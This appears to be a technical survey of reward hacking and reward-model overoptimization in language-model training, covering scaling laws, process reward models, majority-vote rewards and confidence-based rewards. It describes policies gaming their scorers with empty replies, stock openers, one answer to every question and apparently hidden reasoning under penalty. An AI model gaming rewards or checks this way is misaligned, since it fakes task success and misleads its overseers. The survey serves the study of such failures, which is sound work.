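Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy optimises a learned score for whole responses. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then trained the policy to maximise the score from one of these smaller models. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

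They measured how far the policy had moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the trained policy π's responses, where π₀ is the original policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was

best of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the scorer's errors reduce the benefit. The first curve, for picking the best of n samples, peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero gain at twice that distance. The second, for reinforcement learning, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

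Larger scorers and more preference data improved gold scores. A larger policy did not exploit the scorer more than a smaller one, contrary to what the researchers expected. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The same rise and fall appears when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training criteria kept rising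 to 72%.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If the scorer learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

Moving much further than log M therefore adds risk but no benefit. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

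Training on an imperfect score does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true reward. The scores are wrong but still rank all responses correctly, so optimising them does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour responses that training can make more common.

A judge model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it works in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two types of judge for creative writing, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight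 matched comparisons. In one pair of runs, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

Developers can also retrain the scorer on new human feedback as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows the decline but helps less each round.

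### Sums and minimums in training

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the method of combining step scores affects reinforcement learning in mathematics. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. With this sum, learning collapsed by training step 25. The scorer rated planning steps highly and gave low scores to wrong attempts at a solution, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

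They then used the minimum, so every step up to the worst one received the worst step's score and later steps received nothing. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on step scores alone did as well as training on reference answers. The paper gives averages of 49.3% for step scores and 48.3% for reference answers, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3% in both cases. The runs with step scores also reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps needed with reference answers.

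Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the policy began to write empty replies or ones such as "Thank you", and the scorer rated them highly. This scorer processes text from left to right, so it scores an opening remark without information about whether a solution will follow. Another version of the training rule put longer paths at a disadvantage, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as one very long step.

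Supplying reference answers for 10% of the problems kept training stable and gave the best results on all three models tested. Even this mixture failed when the weight of the step scores was doubled on one model. At training step 361, long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

### "Reward Under Attack"

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open scorer under increasing pressure. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is built to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

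They first edited existing solutions. Some edits changed only the style, by rewording a step, changing its length, or reordering its parts. Others broke the logic, for example by inserting an unsupported assumption or by changing the numbers in the question but not the solution. A good scorer should ignore the style edits and sharply lower its score for the edits that broke the logic.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
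|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers passed the style test, but neither detected broken logic reliably. Qwen gave high scores to many solutions that answered a different question. The paper's discussion describes Skywork as better at catching swapped questions, although Qwen's average score dropped more.

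Tiwari and colleagues then used an automated search to find additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight unseen problems, the additions raised the average score given by the smallest Skywork model (1.5 billion parameters) from 0.31 to 0.92. They raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score by at most 0.07 and had no consistent effect on Qwen's score. The researchers think the minimum explains Qwen's resistance.

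Finally, they trained a small policy on problems from AIME 2024 with the scorer's output as its only reward. The highest rewards passed 0.9, while accuracy stayed below 4%. With the smallest Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to reply to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

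The researchers tested what Skywork was rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or about 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it is not good evidence of better reasoning either, because the policy still got almost every problem wrong.

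In the earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. The difference in size between the two scorers may explain part of the gap. But a policy trained on a scorer can also learn to use wording that the scorer overrates and that ordinary solutions rarely contain.

The policy could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so the scorer had few right answers to reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a capable policy would lose. Cheng and colleagues used easier problems and a stronger model, and their results suggest that step scores can help for a few hundred updates.

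Scoring a solution by its lowest step score prevents good steps from offsetting a bad one, but it doesn't penalize missing steps. A solution that consists of one harmless sentence gets a high score because it has no bad steps.

### Correct steps that add nothing

A policy can also exploit step scores in responses that do reach an answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. Each sentence of the reasoning received 1 if the answer was right and a checker found that the passage supported the sentence, and −1 otherwise. The models learned to write supported sentences that contributed nothing to the answer, much like the neutral steps that slowed the human labellers in 2023.

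Their remedy is an information-gain penalty. For each sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the checker has accepted the new sentence, the program counts it as redundant and subtracts

0.2 × L

where L is the number of redundant sentences so far that match the same earlier one. The first repetition earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second earns 0.6, and the fifth earns nothing. Counting repetitions of each earlier sentence separately keeps long but useful reasoning from building up penalties.

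On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty raised average accuracy from 61.1% to 62.3% and the share of answers that the passage supported from 77.9% to 79.8%. Another part of the method, which cuts the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, had a much larger effect. Without it, accuracy fell to 54.3% and the share of supported answers to 67.2%.

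The penalty measures similarity, so it catches repetition but not irrelevance. A policy could avoid it by copying a different irrelevant fact from the passage each time. Repetition is still a problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones, and late in training the model repeated the same critique many times. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

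### A narrower consistency reward

A scorer may be more reliable if its task is easier. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. When they rewarded only the final answer on the law questions, the share of responses with logical faults rose from 7% to 31%. In many of these, the reasoning supported one option but the final answer was another.

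Their consistency reward uses a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters to list the options presented as correct in the reasoning. The policy receives a penalty if that list doesn't match its final answer, or if the reasoning contains no clear judgment. This check requires understanding sentences such as "Option A is correct", but no knowledge of law or medicine.

Training has two stages, to keep the policy from exploiting the checker. The first is short and rewards the policy for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. The second drops this requirement and rewards both consistency and the right answer, with no credit for a partly correct set of options. The researchers also recombined options from easy questions to make harder questions, so that the policy could not rely on shortcuts.

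| Average over law and medicine | Before training | Answer reward only | CLARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning matches the answer | 90.5% | 75.3% | 91.8% |
| Answer is right | 39.4% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| Both | 35.5% | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The method prevented the loss of consistency that answer-only training had caused, without reducing accuracy or noticeably improving it. A legal expert and a medical expert each rated 50 responses on a five-point scale, and the average correctness rating rose only from 3.3 to 3.5.

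In one breakdown of the results, 91% of the trained model's wrong answers agreed with its reasoning, so training has to rely on the answer reward to make the answers correct.

Without the first stage as a safeguard, responses became much shorter and more superficial, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have hidden complex reasoning to avoid penalties. In general, penalizing a model for its written reasoning can change what it writes without changing how it behaves.

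The checker also had to be capable enough. A 7-billion-parameter model caught 94% of inconsistencies, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model caught 40% and led to poorer responses when used in training. When the larger model looked for any error in the reasoning, instead of only inconsistencies, 51.1% of responses were both right and consistent, slightly below the result of answer-only training. Checking only for inconsistencies still lengthened training from about eight hours to more than a day.

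## Agreement among sampled answers as a reward

A learned scorer needs labelled steps and a second model to read them. A vote among the policy's own answers needs neither, because methods such as GRPO already have the policy write several responses to each question. A program extracts the final answers, finds the most frequent one, and gives each response y the majority-vote reward:

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most frequent answer, 0 otherwise

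This reward uses agreement among sampled answers in place of a reference answer. It builds on self-consistency, a 2022 technique for getting better answers from a model without further training. The model writes several reasoning paths, and the user takes the final answer that most of them share. "Consistency" here means only that separate responses agree on an answer, so the statements within a response may still contradict each other.

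### How much a vote can find out

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sampled response is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that most of 15 responses are right is

Σ from k = 8 to 15 of C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

| Chance that one response is right | Majority of 15 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 79% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 2% |

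Taking more samples identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is true. On a question the model usually gets wrong, a vote over many samples is therefore less likely to be correct than a single response.

When a problem has many possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most frequent. It can win with 30% of the responses if the errors are scattered, but lose with 45% if another 50% give the same wrong answer. Voting therefore works well on problems where errors are varied and unrelated, and badly where one error is common.

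Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, similarly divide the error of a vote into chance variation from using a limited number of samples and bias that remains when the model's most likely answer is wrong. They point out that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

Voting also discards the margin, since an answer becomes the label whether it gets 8 of 15 votes or all 15. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this loss of information as a basic limitation of the method.

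### Training on the test questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote to train models on the test questions without the answers, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. The policy generates 64 responses to each question, and a vote over all 64 sets the label, so the labels change as the policy changes. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of those responses.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after | GPQA (science), before and after |
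|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 55.8%, 83.2% | 33.2%, 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9%, 46.7% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |

The gains in mathematics are large, but they may not all come from better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those in the middle. Its responses to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. Training cut them to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%. Because the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those in the middle, it probably had some trouble other than mathematics, and part of the gain may come from learning to finish a response and state an answer.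 On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

Gains on Qwen models are hard to interpret for another reason. Rahman, Shen and colleagues note in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that earlier researchers found random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as reference answers did, and that this effect often did not carry over to other model families.

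### How training can beat the initial vote

A trained model can become more accurate than the vote that supplied its first labels. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the average accuracy of single responses from a trained model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the original model's vote. This is partly because training on one question can help with another. If the model learns a useful method from questions on which the vote is right, it may apply that method to a question on which the vote was wrong, and the next vote on that question may then be right. Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one benchmark improved accuracy on others, which supports this explanation.

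Their other explanation is the "lucky hit". If the vote picks a wrong label, any response with a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

A reward accuracy of 92% doesn't guarantee that training reinforces correct answers. Suppose a policy writes ten responses to a question, all wrong. Two say 7, and the other eight each give a different number. The vote rewards the two 7s. Eight of the ten rewards are correct, since a ground-truth reward would be 0 for every response. But under GRPO, the 7s get an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, so all the reinforcement goes to a wrong answer. Ground-truth rewards would have left the policy unchanged.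 If one of the other eight responses had been right, training on the vote would have made it less likely.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, also dispute the favourable reading of lucky hits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the share of responses that gave the most frequent answer. This share rose much faster when the reward was based on the vote than when it was based on reference answers. Once the share reached its limit, around step 125, accuracy levelled off too. They attribute this to the policy's tendency to converge on an answer whether or not it is right.

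Training on votes instead of reference answers appears to lose more accuracy on harder problems. On MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues found that their voting method came close to training on the test answers. Yang and colleagues made the same comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 80.4% on MATH-500 after training on votes and 90.8% after training on the answers. On AIME 2024, it scored 22.1% and 62.7% respectively. A model trained on the answers to AIME's 30 test questions can memorise them, so the AIME gap overstates how much better labels would improve its general ability.

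### One answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested the same reward on larger training sets in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards and another with reference answers, then tested both on competition problems that were not in the training data. For each update, the model generated 32 responses to each of 16 questions.

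On two of the three training sets, training on the vote did about as well at its peak as training on reference answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 difficult problems. On DAPO, the two methods performed similarly at first, but accuracy with the vote peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at 75% of the final accuracy reached with reference answers. It then fell sharply, while training on reference answers continued to improve the model. Accuracy with the vote also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

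The reward suddenly rose as accuracy fell. The policy had begun to write an almost random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This strategy earns the maximum reward, because when all responses end in the same answer, each one matches the majority answer.

Test-time training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 did not collapse in this way, although the policy again settled on a single answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a policy can quickly fix a separate answer for each of 30 questions. All the responses in a group then receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. With thousands of questions, new disagreements keep arising, and giving the same answer to every question is a simple way to end them. This conjecture would explain why small test sets make the method look more stable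 than it is.

Random text before a constant answer is at least easy to notice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, print a less obvious case from a model trained on majority-vote rewards. The question asks for m + n, where m/n is the simplest form of

3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3))

The policy correctly arrived at 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The researchers attribute this to the reward for agreement, since a wrong answer earns the full reward whenever it is the most frequent among the sampled answers.

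A vote on answers doesn't take the reasoning into account, so it provides no pressure towards consistent statements or valid steps. In a group where most responses end in 0, a response with this same derivation that ended in 142 would have received no reward. Likewise, when most responses are right, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful proof. Lin and colleagues' check for multiple-choice questions targets this kind of mismatch by comparing the answer supported by the reasoning with the answer given.

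### Which models improve

Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 questions with majority-vote rewards. Only models that had received extra pretraining in mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B made temporary gains on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps.

They also measured how many wrong labels a model can tolerate by replacing some of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, the label a mistaken vote would produce. In mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models did worse once half were wrong, and in mathematics their training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that they were memorising. These labels stayed fixed, however, whereas a policy trained on its own votes can raise its reward by changing the labels.

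The difference between the model families seems to come from what the models learned earlier. Researchers used a language model to judge Llama's mathematical solutions, and it often rated the reasoning given with correct answers as not supporting them. They then trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. Afterwards, training on votes improved the model. Solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

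Other results for Llama are more favourable. Zuo and colleagues raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 61.6% by training on the test questions, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues raised it from 39.2% to 46.8% by training on separate questions. The experiments differ in their questions and settings, and none isolates the cause. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when training without labels works.

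### Scoring the path's progress toward its answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, bring the intermediate steps into the reward. Their method, CoVo, cuts each reasoning path after every step and asks how likely the model would be to give each candidate answer at that point. The candidates are all the different final answers in the group. If sᵢ is the question plus the first i steps, the distance from sᵢ to an answer y is

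d(sᵢ, y) = −(1/|y|) × Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | sᵢ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. A likely answer has a small distance. CoVo then calculates two features for a path with T cuts, numbered from 0 to T − 1:

consistency = the share of cuts at which the path's own final answer is the nearest
volatility = (the number of the last cut at which it is not the nearest) / T

Suppose a path has five cuts, numbered 0 to 4. If its own answer is the nearest at cuts 2, 3 and 4 but not at 0 and 1, its consistency is 3/5 = 0.6 and its volatility is 1/5 = 0.2. If another path's own answer is the nearest at every cut except 3, its consistency is 4/5 = 0.8 and its volatility is 3/5 = 0.6.

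The simpler version of the reward subtracts volatility from consistency and averages the result over all paths that end in the same answer. If each of the two example paths is the only one with its answer, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. To reduce the effect of outliers, the main version treats each path as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds the arrows for all paths with the same answer, then divides the length of the combined arrow by the number of paths to get the reward. The method also adds a "curiosity" bonus for less predictable steps.

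Zhang, Yao and colleagues state that the two versions respond to consistency and volatility in the same direction, but this does not hold for the arrow formula. Volatility turns an arrow without changing its length, so it has no effect on the reward for a single path. The two example paths therefore receive 0.6 and 0.8, which reverses their order. With several paths, volatility matters only when it differs between them. Two paths, each with consistency 0.6, receive about 0.56 if their volatilities are 0.2 and 0.9. Raising the lower volatility to 0.9 increases the reward to 0.6.

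Consistency and volatility both separate right answers from wrong ones in a model's ordinary output. Average consistency on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.82 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones. Average volatility on MATH-500 was 0.27 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones. The gains from training on these features are harder to distinguish from those of a plain vote. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, and the results in the reference-answer row come from the same training algorithm as CoVo.

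| Reward | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0% | 63.6% | 76.4% |
| Majority vote | 51.0% | 67.8% | 78.2% |
| CoVo | 51.2% | 68.2% | 78.4% |
| Reference answers | 51.6% | 67.6% | 78.2% |

CoVo beats the voting reward by one or two problems out of 500. Its rewards also stayed accurate during training, while voting rewards were less stable, and this is better evidence in its favour. The curiosity bonus contributed little on this test, since Llama scored 51.6% without it. Training on the bonus alone made the model worse than no training. CoVo also needs extra computation. For a single question with 16 ten-step paths and five different answers, it must calculate 800 distances.

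The accompanying theory does not show that the score tracks truth. One result gives a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to an answer, but that answer can be wrong. Another shows that the true reward will rise within a certain time, which is shorter if the favoured answer was already likely. This second result assumes that the score is reliable, because it requires the reward to rank that answer highest and rarely score a wrong path as right.

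CoVo does not measure validity either. A path that commits to a wrong answer in its first line and repeats it will score well, while one that corrects a mistake late will score badly. The first cut comes before any reasoning, so a model whose answer is already fixed at that point gets credit even if its steps don't affect the answer. CoVo uses reasoning paths to choose between answers and gives all paths with the same final answer one consistency score, so a valid derivation scores no higher on consistency than an invalid one that reaches the same result.

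### Keeping the vote from drifting

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of questions with known answers. One per cent of DAPO, or about 174 questions, was enough to find a good stopping point, so the method still needs some labels, but not many.

They also took all the labels from the original model's votes and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, with about the same accuracy. Giving every question the same answer no longer earns a high reward, because that answer matches only the few questions with that label. Third, they trained on the easiest third of DAPO. When they chose those questions by how strongly the original model's responses agreed, which requires no reference answers, training collapsed much later and accuracy was comparable to training on the full set with reference answers.

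Zhang, Zhu and colleagues developed two methods that keep the labels partly separate from the responses they reward. In Co-rewarding-I, another language model rewrites each question in different words. The majority answer to the original then labels the responses to the rewritten version, and vice versa. In Co-rewarding-II, the labels come from votes by a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each update,

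new teacher weights = α × old teacher weights + (1 − α) × policy weights

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the old weights still make up about 37% of the teacher after 100 updates. At 0.9999 they make up 99%, so late in training the teacher hardly moves. A third version combines the two methods.

The results below are for Qwen3-4B, which started at 71.2% on MATH-500 and 21.1% on AMC.

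| Reward | Trained on MATH: MATH-500 | Trained on MATH: AMC | Trained on DAPO: MATH-500 | Trained on DAPO: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 77.4% | 45.3% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Rewritten questions (I) | 78.8% | 46.1% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher (II) | 78.0% | 45.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Both (III) | 78.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Reference answers | 78.6% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

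The repairs add little on the easier training set. On the harder one, the slow teacher prevents most of the damage, but reference answers remain clearly better. Rewriting the questions, as Co-rewarding-I does, did not by itself prevent collapse on DAPO. This is unsurprising, because a policy can earn the full agreement reward by answering "0" to both wordings of a question.

The slowly updated teacher did better than a fixed one. With Qwen3-8B trained on DAPO, removing the updates lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 78.0%, and the accuracy of the teacher's labels stayed almost flat instead of improving. Shafayat and colleagues had found little benefit from updating labels, but they compared fixed labels with labels from the current policy, which are the easiest to manipulate. Slow updates appear to keep some of the benefit of updating with less risk of manipulation. All of these labels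 still come from recent versions of one model, and Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that correlated errors become a greater danger as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

Other repairs filter the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes SCRL, which treats an answer as correct only if agreement on it meets strict criteria. It also uses negative labels, which steer the policy away from some answers without steering it toward a particular one. Yang, Xia and colleagues give less weight to questions that draw very few distinct answers. This change and a vote that takes the model's confidence into account together raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.8%.

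A strict threshold removes chance errors much better than it removes bias. In the earlier case of 15 responses and two possible answers, a strict threshold might require at least 12 responses to agree. If each response is right with probability 0.6, only about 9% of questions pass, and the majority answer is right on 98% of those. If the probability is 0.4, the same share passes, but the majority answer is wrong on 98% of those. The filter helps overall if answers with strong agreement are more often right than wrong across the training set. It offers no protection after a collapse, because every response then agrees.

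Wang and colleagues base their method on the distinction between chance and bias. It makes smaller updates when a vote could easily have gone the other way, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They designed it to limit the harm from chance variation and do not claim that it corrects bias.

Correct answers can also disappear during training. If the probability of the right answer has fallen to 1%, a group of 32 responses will contain no right answer 72% of the time, so even a ground-truth reward would usually have nothing to reinforce. TTRL-Guard is meant to detect correct answers that are vanishing. Without labels, though, losing a correct answer looks much like eliminating an error, which training is supposed to do.

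Telling a correct popular answer from a wrong one requires some independent evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next. It uses external tools to check answers, so that a verified answer can overturn the most popular one. This works only for questions that a tool can check.

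## Entropy and confidence as rewards

A confidence score can be calculated from a single response on any subject, while a vote needs several responses that end in answers a program can compare. The score comes from the model's next-token probabilities and takes almost no extra computation. Researchers hope that a model's confidence drops when its reasoning goes wrong.

### Four measures of confidence

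Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at position t. The entropy at that position is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. To score a response, a program adds up or averages the entropies at the response's T token positions and gives a higher reward for a lower total or average.

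Sequence probability, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Some methods instead sum or average the logarithms of the token probabilities.

Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from one in which all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely:

self-certainty = −(1 / (T × V)) × Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v))

A higher value means more confidence. The table shows one position in a vocabulary of four tokens.

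| Probabilities of the four tokens | Highest probability | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.75 | 1.61 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

The second row is nearly an even split between two tokens, and the model is less confident there than in the first row according to entropy but more confident according to self-certainty. Self-certainty averages over the whole vocabulary, which has around 100,000 tokens in a real model, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. A model can therefore score well on self-certainty while being undecided between two tokens.

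All three measures react to wording. A model that hesitates between "The answer is 12" and "So we get 12" has high entropy at the first token, although both sentences mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) address this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. A program samples several responses to a question, groups them by meaning and calculates

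semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

where P(c), in the simplest version, is the share of responses in group c. Suppose ten responses name the capital of Australia. If six say Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten say Canberra in different words, it is zero. It is also zero if all ten say Sydney. Semantic entropy therefore detects answers that vary in meaning from one sample to the next, but not an error that the model repeats steadily.

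Semantic entropy gives one number per question, so it cannot be used directly as a reward in GRPO, which compares responses to the same question. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) instead rewards each response by the share of samples that have the same meaning as that response. In the first example, the answers Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne would receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This reward is a graded version of the majority vote that also works for answers a program cannot match word for word. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

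GRPO compares responses to the same question, so confidence must separate the right responses from the wrong ones. Good calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, does not guarantee this. A model might give every response to easy questions 90% confidence and every response to hard ones 30%, and be right exactly that often. It would be perfectly calibrated, but all its responses to a given question would have the same confidence, so GRPO could not use confidence to tell them apart. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that well-calibrated methods often have trouble telling good paths from bad ones within a question.

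### Training on confidence alone

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, lowered entropy in three ways. They fine-tuned a model on its own unlabelled outputs, used negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and adjusted the next-token probabilities during generation without any training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reinforcement-learning version matched or outperformed GRPO trained on 60,000 labelled examples. With the version that needs no training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. That version changes no weights, so the ability must already have been in the model, which is also how Agarwal and colleagues interpret their results.

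*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* supports the same interpretation. It reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from about ten updates on a single unlabelled example, which is too little training to teach a model much mathematics. The updates mainly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely.

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested RENT, a method whose reward is the negative of the average token entropy. They also trained the models with a reward only for correct formatting, to check whether the models were just learning to format their answers. The table gives accuracy for three of the six models.

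| Model | GSM8K: before | Format reward | Entropy reward | MATH-500: before | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.1% | 39.3% | 49.2% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |

For MATH-500, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. Only GSM8K, of the five benchmarks, had separate training questions. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward by 10 points with Mistral, but the two were within about a point for the other five models. Several of those five had little room to improve on GSM8K, so the small differences are weak evidence against the method. Still, most of the evidence that it improves performance on new questions comes from one model.

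With Qwen2.5-7B, RENT averaged 57.7% over the five benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for a majority-vote reward, 55.5% for self-certainty and 52.8% for random rewards. Most of its lead came from the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that RENT cannot match training on reference answers, and that it could "fail catastrophically" because a model can be confidently wrong.

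In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems, using self-certainty as the reward. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B. The last two columns show scores for writing code and predicting what code will output, which were not part of the training.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
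| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Reference answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

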